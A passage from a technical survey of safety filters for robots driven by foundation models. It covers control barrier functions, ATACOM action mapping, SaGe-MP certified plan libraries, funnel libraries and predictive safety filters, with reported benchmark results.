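The program minimises the change to one command, and neither its objective nor its constraint includes the task. If the fingertip heads straight for the centre of the sphere because its target is on the far side, the filter only reduces the approach speed, so the fingertip creeps towards the surface and gets stuck there. Moving to the side early would have changed the first command more but let the robot reach its target. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses such unwanted resting points.

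Hu and colleagues' results show this difference between safety and task success. They tested AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark with 1,600 episodes in which everyday objects obstruct the arm. With translation and rotation both enabled, the share of episodes without a collision rose from 17.1% to 68.9%, and task success rose from 57.8% to 67.5%. On the long tasks, collision-free episodes rose from 16.5% to 59.8%, but success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues observed that the filter can push the arm into positions rare in the VLA's training data, such as unusually high ones, from which the VLA may not recover.

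Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions mainly to errors in identifying and locating obstacles, and partly to arm links that the filter does not guard. Their theorem assumes accurate perception and covers only the gripper.

### Robots commanded by force or torque

So far the command has been a velocity. If it is a force or torque, the condition on ḣ no longer works.

If the fingertip has mass m and u is the force on it, then u changes the acceleration, but ḣ depends only on the current velocity, so u does not appear in the condition. The vector a is zero, and the closed formula would divide by zero. When the condition fails, no command can restore it at that instant, and Hobbs and colleagues note that even unlimited force doesn't help.

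Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, show the same problem for a car that must keep its distance from the car ahead. The relative degree of h is the number of times one has to differentiate it before the command appears, which is two for the car and for the fingertip with mass. Their solution builds a second function from the first:

ψ = ḣ + α₁h

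The filter then enforces ψ̇ ≥ −α₂ψ, or, written out,

ḧ + (α₁ + α₂)ḣ + α₁α₂h ≥ 0

The force appears linearly in the second derivative ḧ, so the filter can use the same kind of quadratic program. The proof applies the earlier argument twice. The first application shows that ψ stays non-negative, which means that ḣ ≥ −α₁h. This is the original barrier condition, so the second application shows that h stays non-negative too. Xiao and Belta allow other increasing functions in place of the constants and repeat the construction for higher relative degrees. Ames and colleagues' exponential barrier functions correspond to the version with constants.

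The double argument requires ψ as well as h to be non-negative at the start. For example, with α₁ = α₂ = 2, suppose the fingertip moves straight towards the sphere from 5 cm away. At 0.10 m/s, ψ is exactly zero, and the filter requires a deceleration of at least 0.2 m/s². At 0.30 m/s, ψ is −0.20 m/s and the guarantee does not apply, even though the fingertip is outside the sphere. Raising α₁ to 6 brings this state back into the guaranteed set, but the filter then requires a deceleration of at least 1.8 m/s², although steady braking at 0.9 m/s² would stop the fingertip in time. No value of α₁ extends the guarantee to a fingertip that is already at the surface and moving inwards.

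If the motors can't supply the required deceleration, the guarantee fails. Xiao and Belta multiply the α functions by small factors so that braking begins earlier and more gently. They simulated a car travelling at 20 m/s, 100 m behind one travelling at 13.89 m/s, with a minimum gap of 10 m and braking limited to 0.4 times gravity. They found factors that kept the required braking within the limit, then left that limit out of the quadratic program, so the method depends on having tuned the factors for the situations the car will meet. With linear α functions, the gap had shrunk to within a millimetre of the minimum after 20 seconds, while with quadratic ones it was still 13 m above the minimum.

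Another solution is to include the braking distance in h from the start, as 2bd − v² does for the car approaching a wall. That function has relative degree one while the car is moving. Full braking at the rate b always satisfies its barrier condition, so the filter never requires more than the brakes can deliver. Ames and colleagues generalise this by defining h as the smallest clearance the robot would have if it began a fixed evasive manoeuvre now. This seems preferable when the manoeuvre is simple, but for an arm with many joints, calculating that clearance and its gradient may require a simulation at every step.

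The command's influence can also vanish in particular states. *A model-free approach to control barrier functions for higher-order systems* (2026) gives an example in which the factor multiplying the command is −z₁, where z₁ is a state variable. At z₁ = 0 the command has no effect on the second derivative, and no choice of α functions makes the candidate a valid higher-order barrier. *High-order Barrier Functions* (2021) uses a definition that lets the factor reach zero, but the condition must then hold in those states whatever the command is. A team should look for such states before it relies on the proof.

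### Mapping actions into a safe space

Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models*, correct a pretrained model's actions with a module called ATACOM. At each state, ATACOM constructs a set of safe directions of motion and uses the model's output to set how far the robot moves along each, rather than searching for the closest permitted action. They first tested it in robot air hockey with Octo, an open-source robot model.

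In the theory by Liu and colleagues, each constraint has a slack variable μ, which equals the remaining clearance while the robot is safe. The equation h − μ = 0 defines a surface in the combined space of robot states and slack variables, and the robot stays safe as long as it moves along this surface with μ ≥ 0. The slack variable changes at the rate α(μ)u_μ, where u_μ is a virtual command and α(0) = 0. Because u_μ is bounded, μ can shrink towards zero but cannot reach it in finite time. The safe directions are therefore those tangent to the surface.

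Tölle, Gruner and colleagues describe the resulting command as a sum in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025):

a_safe = a_drift + a_error + B(s)a_model

The drift term cancels changes in the constraints that happen without a command. The error term pulls the robot back after it violates a constraint. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022) explains that this correction is necessary because the controller runs in discrete steps. The matrix B(s) converts the model's action into motion along the safe directions.

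The fingertip example shows how this differs from projection. Suppose α(μ) = 2μ and the safe directions have unit length, with one sideways and one combining approach with a change in μ. At a clearance of 5 cm, the module multiplies the approach speed by about 0.1. This reduces the proposed 0.30 m/s to 0.03 m/s, whereas the quadratic program reduces it to 0.10 m/s. The sideways speed remains 0.10 m/s. The module would also reduce a proposed approach of 0.08 m/s to 0.008 m/s, although the quadratic program would leave it unchanged. It slows a retreat by the same factor. A steeper slack function reduces this distortion, and the mapping hardly changes the action far from the hazard.

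Like the barrier filter, the module needs a control-affine model and differentiable constraints. It uses linear algebra instead of an optimisation solver, and Tölle and colleagues run it at 60 updates per second while the VLA runs at 15. Avoiding the solver probably saves little time on simple problems, since AEGIS needs only a third of a millisecond. Liu and colleagues' proof also requires the robot to have at least as many independent commands as constraints at their limits at any one time, and they note that actuator limits can still rule out a solution. The formula's pseudo-inverse returns a best approximation even when the equations have no solution. A quadratic program's solver reports this case, but here an engineer has to add a check for it. Under bounded disturbances, Liu and colleagues prove only that any violation is bounded, not that none occurs.

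ATACOM was originally a tool for reinforcement learning, where the agent can learn what its actions do after the mapping. *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that training fails if the constraints keep changing, because the mapping changes with them and the same action then has different effects. A VLA with fixed weights has never learned the mapping.

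The tests suggest that a VLA can often still complete its task when the module corrects its actions. Tölle and colleagues fine-tuned π0, a predecessor of π0.5, on about 300 demonstrations and tested it on a physical arm in three pick-and-place tasks. With the module, every trajectory was safe, and average task success was similar to that without it. Success rose on the easiest task, where the gripper no longer hit the table, and fell on the hardest. Successful runs took 25 seconds on average instead of 23, but picking up a ball next to a large box took 30 seconds instead of 23. In simulated air hockey, Octo violated the constraints without the module, even though all its fine-tuning demonstrations were safe.

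Tölle and colleagues compared the module only with unfiltered models, so it is unclear whether mapping or projection works better for a fixed VLA. Projection is easier to audit because it leaves every permitted action unchanged, so any difference between the proposed and executed commands means the filter intervened.

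## Replacing a proposed plan with one that a certified controller can follow

A barrier filter corrects one command at a time, which is why the fingertip in the earlier example got stuck in front of the sphere. When the foundation model outputs a whole plan, the filter can replace all of it, so the robot can go round an obstacle and still reach its goal. Nath and colleagues do this with a method called SaGe-MP. Before the task, they sample plans from the model and store those that a small tracking controller can provably follow to the goal without a collision. During the task, the model proposes a plan and the robot follows the closest stored one.

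A sampled plan is only a list of points, so the method works for models far too large to verify. The verifier treats the list as a constant, whatever network produced it, and analyses only the tracking controller and the robot's motion model.

### A small controller that follows any plan

The tracking controller is a neural network with at most 100 neurons. At step k, its input is the difference between the robot's current state x and each of the next N points p of the plan:

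e(k) = [p(k+1) − x(k), …, p(k+N) − x(k)]

The controller outputs the command without receiving the image or the instruction. It only has to correct deviations and prepare for the next few points in the plan, so two hidden layers of eight neurons were enough for most of the experiments. Nath and colleagues train it by simulating short runs and penalising distance from the plan. The same controller can follow plans from different models. On a wheeled robot, a controller trained only on plans from a neural ODE (a network that gives a direction of travel at every point) also followed plans from a vision-language model.

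In one comparison, larger controllers tracked better and the robot's true reachable set shrank. But the verifier's bounds on that set grew, as they generally do for larger networks. The bounds for a neural ODE planner with three hidden layers of 256 neurons grew without limit, even though its simulated trajectories stayed close together.

The training also penalises commands beyond the motors' limits but doesn't rule them out. An engineer should therefore include the limits in the verified motion model, or bound the commands as well as the states (assumption 4).

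### Certifying one plan

The verifier combines the controller and the motion model into a single step and repeats it, usually 100 times. The result is one large function from the starting state and the disturbances to the state at every later step. If z collects all these uncertain inputs, the verifier finds matrices and vectors such that

Ψz + a ≤ x(k) ≤ Φz + b

for every z in the permitted ranges. The smallest value of the left side and the largest value of the right side then give a box that contains every state the robot can be in at step k. These extremes are easy to calculate because both sides are linear in z.

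A simple example shows why the controller matters so much. Suppose a robot starts within 15 cm of its planned position, and a disturbance can push it by up to 1 cm per step. Without correction, the bound on its error grows to 1.15 m after 100 steps. If the controller removes a fifth of the error at each step, the bound after k steps is

5 cm + 10 cm × 0.8ᵏ

The required clearance shrinks towards 5 cm, so a plan that passes 10 cm from an obstacle is acceptable from step 4 onwards but not at the start.

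Nath and colleagues first discard any plan that itself hits an obstacle or misses the goal, because this check takes little computation. They then calculate the boxes for each remaining plan, and store the plan only if every box is clear of obstacles and the last box lies inside the goal region.

The certificate covers the robot's state only at the discrete steps. The paper's drone models use steps of 0.05 seconds, so a drone flying at 2 m/s would move 10 cm between steps. The team has to add a margin for this motion or bound it separately (assumption 5).

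### Following the nearest stored plan

At run time, SaGe-MP compares the new proposal τ with each stored plan τᵢ and picks the one with the smallest total squared distance:

Σₖ ‖τᵢ(k) − τ(k)‖²

This method projects the proposed plan onto a finite set of certified plans. Unlike the barrier filter, it changes even a safe proposal, because the robot only follows stored plans. The safety claim doesn't depend on the proposal, because during the task the model only affects which certified plan the robot follows.

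The distance compares points with the same step number, so a plan that takes the same route half a second later counts as different. It also doesn't account for the instruction. In one hardware test, Nath and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a route that passed over a burger and avoided all the other food and drink items. The nearest stored path could run just beside the burger and so fail to meet the request. A team should therefore build the library from the current instruction and log the distance between each proposal and its replacement.

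In both hardware tests that Nath and colleagues describe, the robot stayed inside its calculated boxes. Comparing the measured state with the stored box at each step takes little computation, so it can also serve as a check in normal use. If the state is outside its box, the motion model or the disturbance bound is wrong (assumption 1).

### Results with and without the library

The tests on a planar quadcopter, a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane, separate the effects of tracking and selection. Nath and colleagues drew 126 plans from a diffusion model, which produces a path by gradually removing noise from a random one. When the drone executed the plans without feedback, 78.5% of the runs were safe, compared with 94.4% with the tracking controller. For 108 plans from a flow-matching model, a related type of generator, the tracking controller raised the share of safe runs from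 68.5% to 81.5%. The library contains only plans with a certificate, so every run of a library plan from the same starting set is safe under the stated assumptions.

Tracking can't make a plan safe if it leads through an obstacle, and vision-language models propose many such plans. In a simulated test with a wheeled robot, only 16% of 50 trials were safe when the controller simply tracked the model's plans, even though the prompt said not to cross the blue circles that served as obstacles. The stored plans were all certified from the same starting set. At a 16% safety rate, a team would have to draw more than six plans on average for each one it can store, since certification requires more than one safe run.

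Nath and colleagues also tested a barrier function learned by a neural network, which overrode the tracking controller when a command appeared unsafe. Only 46.4% of 1,000 runs stayed safe. This figure comes from one learned barrier on one task and can't be generalized to others, but it shows how badly a filter can fail when its training enforces the barrier condition only at sampled states.

Simulation alone can miss rare failures. In another drone test, a million random simulations produced seven collisions, so a team that ran only 10,000 would have had about a 93% chance of seeing none. A single verification was enough to reject the plan because the calculated reachable set overlapped the obstacle. Overlap with an over-approximation doesn't by itself prove that a collision is possible, but the seven simulated collisions showed that it was in this case.

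### How many plans to draw

A small library is as safe as a large one, but it may force the robot to follow a plan quite unlike the proposal. Nath and colleagues prove how quickly this difference shrinks. Let p be the probability that one draw from the model lands close to the proposal. After C independent draws,

Pr(the executed path is within ε of the path from tracking the proposal itself) ≥ 1 − e^(−pC)

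"Close" means within ε/L, where L bounds how much the executed path can change per unit change in the plan. Each draw misses this range with probability 1 − p, so all C draws miss it with probability (1 − p)^C, which is at most e^(−pC). If a draw falls within it, the theorem's assumptions ensure that the draw has a certificate and enters the library. The nearest stored plan is then at most ε/L away, so the executed paths differ by at most ε.

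To keep the chance of a poor match at or below α, the team needs C ≥ ln(1/α)/p draws. The table uses α = 5% and the reported average times to calculate a certificate, which are 123 seconds for a planar drone and 2,153 seconds for a drone with 12 state variables. It assumes that every draw needs a certificate and that the computer calculates the certificates one after another.

| Chance that one draw is close | Draws needed | Planar drone | 12-state drone |
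|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | 1 hour | 18 hours |
| 0.02 | 150 | 5 hours | 90 hours |
| 0.002 | 1,498 | 51 hours | 37 days |

The real time may be shorter, because plans that fail the first obstacle check need no certificate and a graphics card can process several plans at once. But p can be very small. If the distance combines all 100 points of a plan, an error of 1 cm at every point gives a distance of 10 cm. Halving ε also halves the permitted distance between plans, which may reduce p sharply. A rare but sensible proposal also has a small p, so the library is least likely to contain a good match for unusual requests.

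The theorem is about closeness to the model's behaviour and doesn't give a probability of safety. It assumes that the motion has no random disturbance, although the certificates allow for bounded disturbances. It also applies only when the controller could safely follow both the proposal and its neighbours. In practice, a small library of plans may be enough when the model tends to produce a few distinct routes. In the drone test, the diffusion model's routes went either above or below the obstacle, and two stored plans were enough to imitate them well.

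*Policy Library CBF* (2026) instead measures coverage in the worst case, using a distance δ such that every admissible policy's trajectory stays within δ of some library policy's trajectory over the whole horizon. If h changes by at most L_h per unit of distance, and some admissible policy keeps h at or above L_h·δ, then some policy in the library keeps h non-negative. This connects library size to safety, but a team has to bound δ over all admissible behaviours, which is harder than drawing samples.

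### Handing over between controllers

Most tasks need several motions in a row. Each motion's certificate applies only if the robot starts in a certain set of states, so every state in which one motion can end must lie inside the starting set of the next. *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2017) expresses the same idea for controllers that settle at a goal, where one controller "prepares" another if the first one's goal lies in the region from which the second works.

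LQR-trees use this rule to cover a large region with linear-quadratic regulators (LQRs), a standard type of feedback controller. The algorithm works backwards from the goal, adding trajectories that each have their own regulator and a surrounding region in which that regulator works. Every new trajectory leads into a region already in the tree. *LQR-trees with Sampling Based Exploration of the State Space* (Fejlek and Ratschan, 2023) adds a randomised search that finds useful new trajectories in parts of the state space the tree doesn't yet cover.

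An LQR-tree doesn't suit a kitchen where someone may have moved the glass, because its calculation takes place before the robot knows where the obstacles are. Majumdar and Tedrake (2016), in *Funnel Libraries for Real-Time Robust Feedback Motion Planning*, instead store separate manoeuvres and combine them once the robot has detected the obstacles. Around each manoeuvre they calculate a funnel, a set that changes over time and that the robot can't leave under bounded disturbances:

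F(t) = { x : V(t, x) ≤ ρ(t) }

V measures the deviation from the planned trajectory, and ρ is the permitted deviation. If h = ρ − V, the funnel is the safe set h ≥ 0, which moves with the robot. The robot can pass from one funnel to the next if the outlet of the first, F₁(T₁), lies inside the inlet of the second, F₂(0).

Position usually doesn't affect how a drone flies, so the robot can shift a stored funnel to its own position. Checking whether one funnel can follow another then only requires comparing the other variables, such as speed and tilt. Majumdar and Tedrake check all pairs in advance and record the results.

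Their library for a 12-state drone had 21 funnels, each of which took about 20 to 25 minutes to calculate, or seven to nine hours in all. SaGe-MP took longer, at 36 minutes per certificate, although the hardware, disturbances and controllers differ. Its advantage is that its verifier can handle neural controllers and learned motion models. The drone funnels also relied on a cubic approximation of the dynamics and a check at 15 moments along each trajectory, and SaGe-MP avoids both approximations.

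The certificates that Nath and colleagues report would be hard to chain from one motion to the next. For the 12-state drone, the starting set allows an error of 10 cm in each position coordinate but none in the other nine variables. A disturbance during one motion leaves some uncertainty in velocity and tilt, so the motion's final box can't fit inside such a starting set. Even a single flight needs some tolerance in those variables, because no real drone starts with exactly the planned velocity. A team using the method on hardware should recalculate the certificates with realistic ranges for every variable, and expect wider boxes and fewer accepted plans.

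Better controllers can reduce the number of motions a library needs. *Control Design along Trajectories with Sums of Squares Programming* (2012) designs each controller to make its funnel as large as possible, and reports what it calls the first hardware test of such funnels, on a double pendulum with limited torque. *PiP-X* (2022), which uses funnels to replan around moving obstacles, notes that a sparser library gives coarser plans.

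### When no stored plan fits

The published run-time procedure for SaGe-MP always returns the nearest plan in the library. It has no step for an empty library and no limit on the distance between the proposal and its replacement, so a team has to add both. Before the robot moves, the filter should check that the measured state lies in the plan's starting set and that the plan's boxes are clear of current obstacles. If no plan passes, the robot should stay where it is or use a fallback controller while the model proposes another plan.

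The reachable set depends only on the plan, the controller and the motion model, so when obstacles change, the filter can keep the boxes and repeat only the collision check. Nath and colleagues tested this with a grid of starting regions for the planar drone. Checking which regions were still safe under a new arrangement of obstacles took 0.122 seconds, compared with about two minutes for a new certificate. This is fast enough for furniture moved between tasks. But a person walking at 1.4 m/s covers 17 cm during the recheck, and the result assumes that the obstacles then stay still for the rest of the motion.

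Majumdar and Tedrake repeat the check during the motion. Their robot chooses a new funnel when it finishes the scheduled part of the current one, when its state leaves the funnel, or when a newly detected obstacle overlaps the funnel. The proof guarantees that the state stays in the funnel if the disturbance stays within an assumed bound, so if the state leaves, the disturbance must have exceeded that bound. With 20 funnels for a simulated ground vehicle, the planner could run about 50 times per second even when it had to check every funnel.

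If every funnel is blocked, the robot performs a failsafe manoeuvre, such as stopping or hovering. Majumdar and Tedrake assume that this manoeuvre works from any state in which the robot may have to replan. Much of the guarantee depends on that assumption. An arm moving quickly towards a glass may have no room left to brake, even if each of its earlier motions had a certificate.

For the drone, they also derive conditions under which the failsafe is unnecessary. The obstacles must not be too close to the drone at the start of a manoeuvre, too deep in the direction of flight, or too wide for the library's manoeuvres to get around. The gaps between them must be wide enough for a funnel and for the spacing between neighbouring manoeuvres. In a forest that meets these conditions, the drone always finds another safe funnel. A team could use a similar calculation to work out how much clutter a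 robot arm's library can handle, though an arm's geometry makes the conditions harder to write down.

The same work shows why the filter should compare funnels rather than distances. A simulated vehicle could drive straight through a narrow gap between two obstacles or swerve around both. The planned swerve stayed farther from the obstacles, but it was more sensitive to uncertainty in the vehicle's speed, and only the route through the gap was guaranteed to be safe.

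### Language models that choose among skills

A language model that calls skills by name can also use a certified library. Each skill needs a certified starting set, and the filter makes the skill unavailable when the robot's state is outside that set. The handover rule restricts the order of the calls. For example, "carry the bottle" may follow "grasp the bottle" only if every certified end state of the grasp is in the starting set for carrying.

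Rules about events need a different kind of proof. *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning* (2024) asked GPT-4o-mini for a program to turn a wheeled robot right at an intersection. Two random seeds produced different programs, and only one satisfied the pedestrian safety rule. A model checker, which examines every possible sequence of events in a simplified model, can detect the violation before the robot moves.

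*VASO* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses the checker's results to improve the skills. Each skill includes a logical rule, a template for plans and a function that translates sensor readings and commands into statements such as "person observed". A typical rule requires the robot to stop in the step after it observes a person. If a plan breaks a rule, the checker identifies the rule, and a language model uses that result to rewrite the skill. With fewer than 100 training samples, the skills reached 97.2% compliance with 11 rules on a wheeled robot and a drone. A team can still check each new plan and refuse those that fail.

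Yang and colleagues state that the guarantee holds only if the translation into statements is correct. If the detector misses a person, a plan can satisfy the rule in the checker even though the robot keeps driving. The logical model also leaves out momentum, so the "stop" command needs its own proof that the robot can stop within the available distance.

A skill library without certificates can make a robot less safe. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) gave language models a set of skills and a VLA, and stated the safety constraint only in words. With GPT-6 Astra, the skills raised average task success from 34.4% to 50.0%, but the safe-success rate fell from 30.9% to 18.8%. The model often used ready-made skills even when they conflicted with the constraint. The effect depends on the model, since with the less capable GPT-5.5, the skills raised the safe-success rate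 from 22.2% to 31.3%.

### Work since SaGe-MP

Certificates now take much less time to compute. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) run the calculation in parallel on a graphics card. Bounding 100 steps took 0.14 seconds for a 12-state drone and 0.20 seconds for six coupled drones with 72 state variables. These times are not directly comparable with SaGe-MP's, because the swarm test covered two seconds of flight and allowed for errors in the starting positions and velocities, whereas SaGe-MP's 12-state test covered five seconds with a new disturbance at every step. Even so, a reduction from half an hour to a fraction of a second makes online checks realistic.

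The method can also bound the motion between control steps, which removes the gap left by SaGe-MP's discrete boxes. Longer motions remain difficult. In tests of a neural drone controller over up to five times the original horizon, the bounds grew to infinity for 42% of trajectories. Dividing the starting set reduced this to 24%. For a simulated ten-joint arm, the bound on the gripper's horizontal position was 1.75 times as wide as the range found by 100,000 samples, and dividing the starting set into 512 parts reduced the ratio to 1.53. Shen and Chou's guarantee applies to the learned motion model, so a team still has to bound the difference between that model and the real robot. Their planner also penalizes an unsafe reachable set rather than ruling it out, so the chosen plan needs a separate pass-or-fail check.

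If checks are fast, the filter can draw a new library for every decision. *Certify, Then Select* (2026) samples several action chunks from an unchanged diffusion policy, certifies each one and executes the certified chunk with the highest estimated value for the task. If none passes, an ordinary filter takes over. The robot executes the policy's own actions whenever a sampled chunk passes, which should keep it closer to the situations the policy was trained on than a large correction would. One version also favors chunks likely to leave the policy with certified options over the next eight decisions.

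In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) put a small verified network inside the policy. The foundation model turns the image and the instruction into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. The small network, which has two layers of 32 neurons, combines these numbers with readings from safety sensors, such as laser distances, to choose the action. The verifier looks for regions of sensor readings and model outputs in which the small network never chooses a forbidden action. Outside these regions, a shield checks each action and replaces unsafe ones.

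For indoor navigation with a small VLA, the certified regions made up 91.2% of the input space. The shield changed 1.13% of the actions and reduced the violation rate from 2.7% to zero, but task success fell from 80.1% to 68.2%. On a physical robot, the success rate over 18 episodes was 61.1% with or without the shield, while the shield cut the collision rate from 27.8% to zero.

This guarantee is weaker than SaGe-MP's in two respects. First, the verifier allows up to 0.5% of the volume to be wrongly certified, with 99.99% confidence in the simulated tests, and a robot that spends much of its time in that part of the input space could violate the rules far more than 0.5% of the time. Second, the proof covers only rules about individual actions, such as not driving forward when an obstacle is close. The team has to show separately that obeying these rules keeps the robot in the safe set.

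## Checking proposals ahead of time and keeping a fallback ready

A barrier filter checks only the present instant, and a library of certified plans can take hours to compute before the task. Other filters check each new proposal a short way ahead while the robot moves, and keep a safe way to stop in case the next proposal fails.

### Reachable sets from recorded motion

Nath and colleagues need a mathematical model of the robot to compute reachable sets. In *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (2025), Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues use recordings of the robot's motion instead. In their system, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o drives a small wheeled robot. The prompt gives the robot's position and heading, its laser-scanner readings and the distance to the goal. GPT-4o returns a forward speed and a turning speed for each of the next few steps.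 When an obstacle is near, the filter computes the reachable set for each step and checks whether any set overlaps the obstacle.

The recordings come from 600 steps of driving in an empty environment. For each step of the plan, the filter fits a linear model to the recordings, centred on the planned motion, and then enlarges the model's prediction:

next set = linear prediction from the current set + noise + fitting error + allowance for gaps in the data

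The fitting error covers the largest mismatch between the linear model and the recordings. The allowance for gaps depends on how far a state and command can be from the nearest recorded ones, and on how quickly the robot's motion can change in between. Suppose the three margins for a robot driving along a line are 2, 1 and 2 mm per step. If earlier errors neither grow nor shrink, the prediction can be off by 5 mm after one step and by 40 mm after eight.

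The method comes from *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis* (Selim, Alanwar and colleagues, 2022). They assume that each disturbance is drawn uniformly at random from a fixed zonotope, a flat-sided symmetric shape that computers can add and stretch with little computation. The proof requires the disturbances to stay within the zonotope, but not to be uniformly distributed. Hafez and colleagues also assume a bounding zonotope but don't give its size, so nobody can check whether their bound would hold on a different floor or with a heavier load (assumption 1).

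The allowance for gaps is harder to justify. The robot's motion doesn't depend on its position, but the recordings still have to cover headings, forward speeds and turning speeds. Even on a regular grid, 600 recordings would provide only about eight values of each, with headings 45 degrees apart. The filter also uses the recordings to estimate how quickly the motion can change, and this estimate can miss a sharp change between two recorded points. Selim and colleagues found 500 steps sufficient in their tests but did not prove it.

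If a reachable set overlaps an obstacle, the filter first tries to repair the plan. It calculates a number v that exceeds 1 exactly when the set and the obstacle are apart, changes the commands in the direction that increases v, and repeats the check. (Hafez and colleagues print this update with the opposite sign, which would push the set further into the obstacle.) If the filter finds no safe plan within one time step, the robot continues with its previous safe plan.

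That is safe only if every accepted plan ends with the robot stopped. Selim and colleagues test for this. Their TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, needs six steps to stop, so they plan eight. Hafez and colleagues plan only three steps for the same type of robot. Three may be enough if each step is long, but they give neither the step length nor the stopping time. Their proof relies on a final stop, but their published algorithm doesn't test for one. Their prompt also asks for speeds of at least 0.1 m/s because GPT-4o otherwise tended to output zero. As a result, GPT-4o's own plans never end in a stop. A team using this method should add a braking manoeuvre to every plan and include it in the check.

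Hafez and colleagues tested the filter in two simulated environments, one with cubic obstacles and one a furnished house, and on a JetRacer, a small physical car. They report no collisions but don't say how many runs they did, so the result doesn't establish a collision rate. The check took 0.04 seconds for three obstacles and three steps, and 0.22 seconds for five obstacles and ten steps. It was not the bottleneck, because GPT-4o's usage limits allowed at most 1.5 plans per second.

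Selim and colleagues provide stronger evidence for the underlying method, though with reinforcement-learning agents that trained with the filter in place. Without a filter, the simulated TurtleBot agent had a collision rate of 48% and reached its goal 42% of the time. With the filter, its collision rate was zero and it reached its goal 57% of the time. The collision rate for a simulated six-rotor drone in wind fell from 63% to zero.

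### Accepting an action only with a safe continuation

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, combine the check and the correction in one optimisation problem. At each step, their predictive safety filter plans N commands and executes only the first:

minimise ‖u₀ − u_model‖ over u₀, …, u_{N−1}

subject to x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i), x_i in X, u_i in U and x_N in S

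X is the set of permitted states, and U is the set of commands the motors can deliver. S is the terminal set, from which a simple known controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely. For an arm among stationary objects, S could contain every collision-free position in which the arm is at rest. The filter doesn't check whether the later commands help with the task, because they are only the fallback.

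For example, suppose a gripper moves towards a wall at 0.30 m/s, can brake at 1 m/s² and receives a command every 0.1 seconds. It needs 4.5 cm to stop. If the model proposes to continue at the same speed, the gripper will cover 3 cm during the next step, so the filter accepts the proposal only if the wall is at least 7.5 cm away. If the wall is 6 cm away, the acceptable command closest to the proposal slows the gripper to 0.25 m/s, and three braking steps then bring it to rest at the wall.

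The terminal set is essential. Suppose the filter looked three steps ahead but didn't require the gripper to be at rest at the end. At 7 cm from the wall, it would accept another step at full speed, because the gripper could then brake for two steps without passing the wall. After that full-speed step, the gripper would be 4 cm from the wall but need 4.5 cm to stop.

With a terminal set S, each solution guarantees a fallback at the next step. Suppose the filter has found commands u₀, …, u_{N−1} that lead into S. After the robot executes u₀, the commands u₁, …, u_{N−1} still lead from its new state into S. If the simple controller keeps the robot inside S, the filter can add one of that controller's commands to the end and have a full N-step plan again. So if the problem has a solution at the start, it has one at every later step, whatever the model proposes. This property is called recursive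 feasibility.

Wabersich and Zeilinger also allow terminal sets that the robot may leave, as long as the simple controller keeps it safe. The N-step problem can then become infeasible, in which case the filter solves the problem with N − 1 steps, then N − 2, and so on. The rest of the old plan is always a solution to the shortened problem. After N failures in a row, the robot has reached S and the simple controller takes over.

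This argument assumes an exact motion model. To allow for model error, Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the limits more for states further ahead. In their pendulum simulation, the limits on the current state are unchanged, while those on the twentieth predicted state are 38% tighter. They prove that for any such tightening, the filter achieves the required probability of safety if the model error is small enough. But the theorem gives no figure for how small, and they chose the tightening for the pendulum by simulation. With the filter, the learning algorithm learned to swing the pendulum up in eight episodes and stayed within the limits, which it broke when run without the filter.

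An unexpectedly large disturbance can still push the robot into a state with no feasible plan. *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) adds slack variables, which let planned states temporarily exceed their limits. The relaxed problem always has a solution, and the method is designed to bring the robot back to states where the original problem is feasible.

### Storing a stop for each action chunk

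An optimisation at every step can be too slow for a fast arm. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter, PACS, that avoids this by fixing the type of fallback in advance. PACS computes a smooth trajectory through the positions in an action chunk. Up to 1,000 times per second, it checks a short piece of this trajectory followed by a braking motion along the same path. If both pass, the robot continues and the filter stores the braking motion. Otherwise the robot executes the last braking motion that passed.

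The check compares the space the arm could occupy with the space a person could reach, given sensor delay, measurement error, and limits on the person's speed and acceleration. For tasks without contact, the arm must be at rest before the two spaces can overlap. When contact is part of the task, the arm's kinetic energy must be below a limit that depends on the possible injury. The limit is 0.265 joules for a hand that can move away, 0.014 joules for a hand that the arm could clamp, and 0.001 joules for a fork near the eye.

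On a physical arm, Römer and colleagues tested four combinations of policy and task, including a handover with the small VLA SmolVLA. Over 30 runs of each combination, average success was 80% with the filter and 79% without it. The filter prevented all violations, while the unfiltered arm was in violation 56% of the time. Violations include moving too fast where a person could reach the arm, even if there is no contact.

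PACS took 0.20 milliseconds per check on average, plus about 5 milliseconds for each new trajectory, while a barrier filter took 0.64 milliseconds per check. In a task where the arm sorted blocks beside a person, it succeeded 80% of the time with PACS and 43% with the barrier filter. PACS works well there because the person eventually moves away. If a stationary object blocks the path, the arm can only stop and wait for the model to propose another path. Römer and colleagues leave this case to future work.

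### Policies with several distinct behaviours

A model may consider passing an obstacle on either side. If the filter considers only the more likely path and that path is blocked, the robot may stop even though the other side is open. Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, therefore give the filter all the candidates. They describe the policy's output as a mixture of M Gaussian distributions, each centred on one candidate trajectory:

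P(x) = Σₘ αₘ N(x; μₘ, Σₘ)

Here μₘ is candidate m, αₘ is its weight and Σₘ is its spread. The filter looks for the trajectory with the highest P(x) among those that satisfy the motion model and the limits. If an obstacle blocks a candidate, every permitted trajectory is far from that candidate, so it adds little to P(x) and the filter tends to choose a trajectory near another candidate. The filter runs one optimisation per step, however many candidates there are.

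Jun and Joa tested the filter in 100 simulated parking scenarios with four possible spaces. In half of them, a wall blocked the spaces that the policy initially preferred. They compared it with a filter that corrects only the most likely candidate and one that corrects all four separately and then picks the best. With a horizon of two seconds, the results were:

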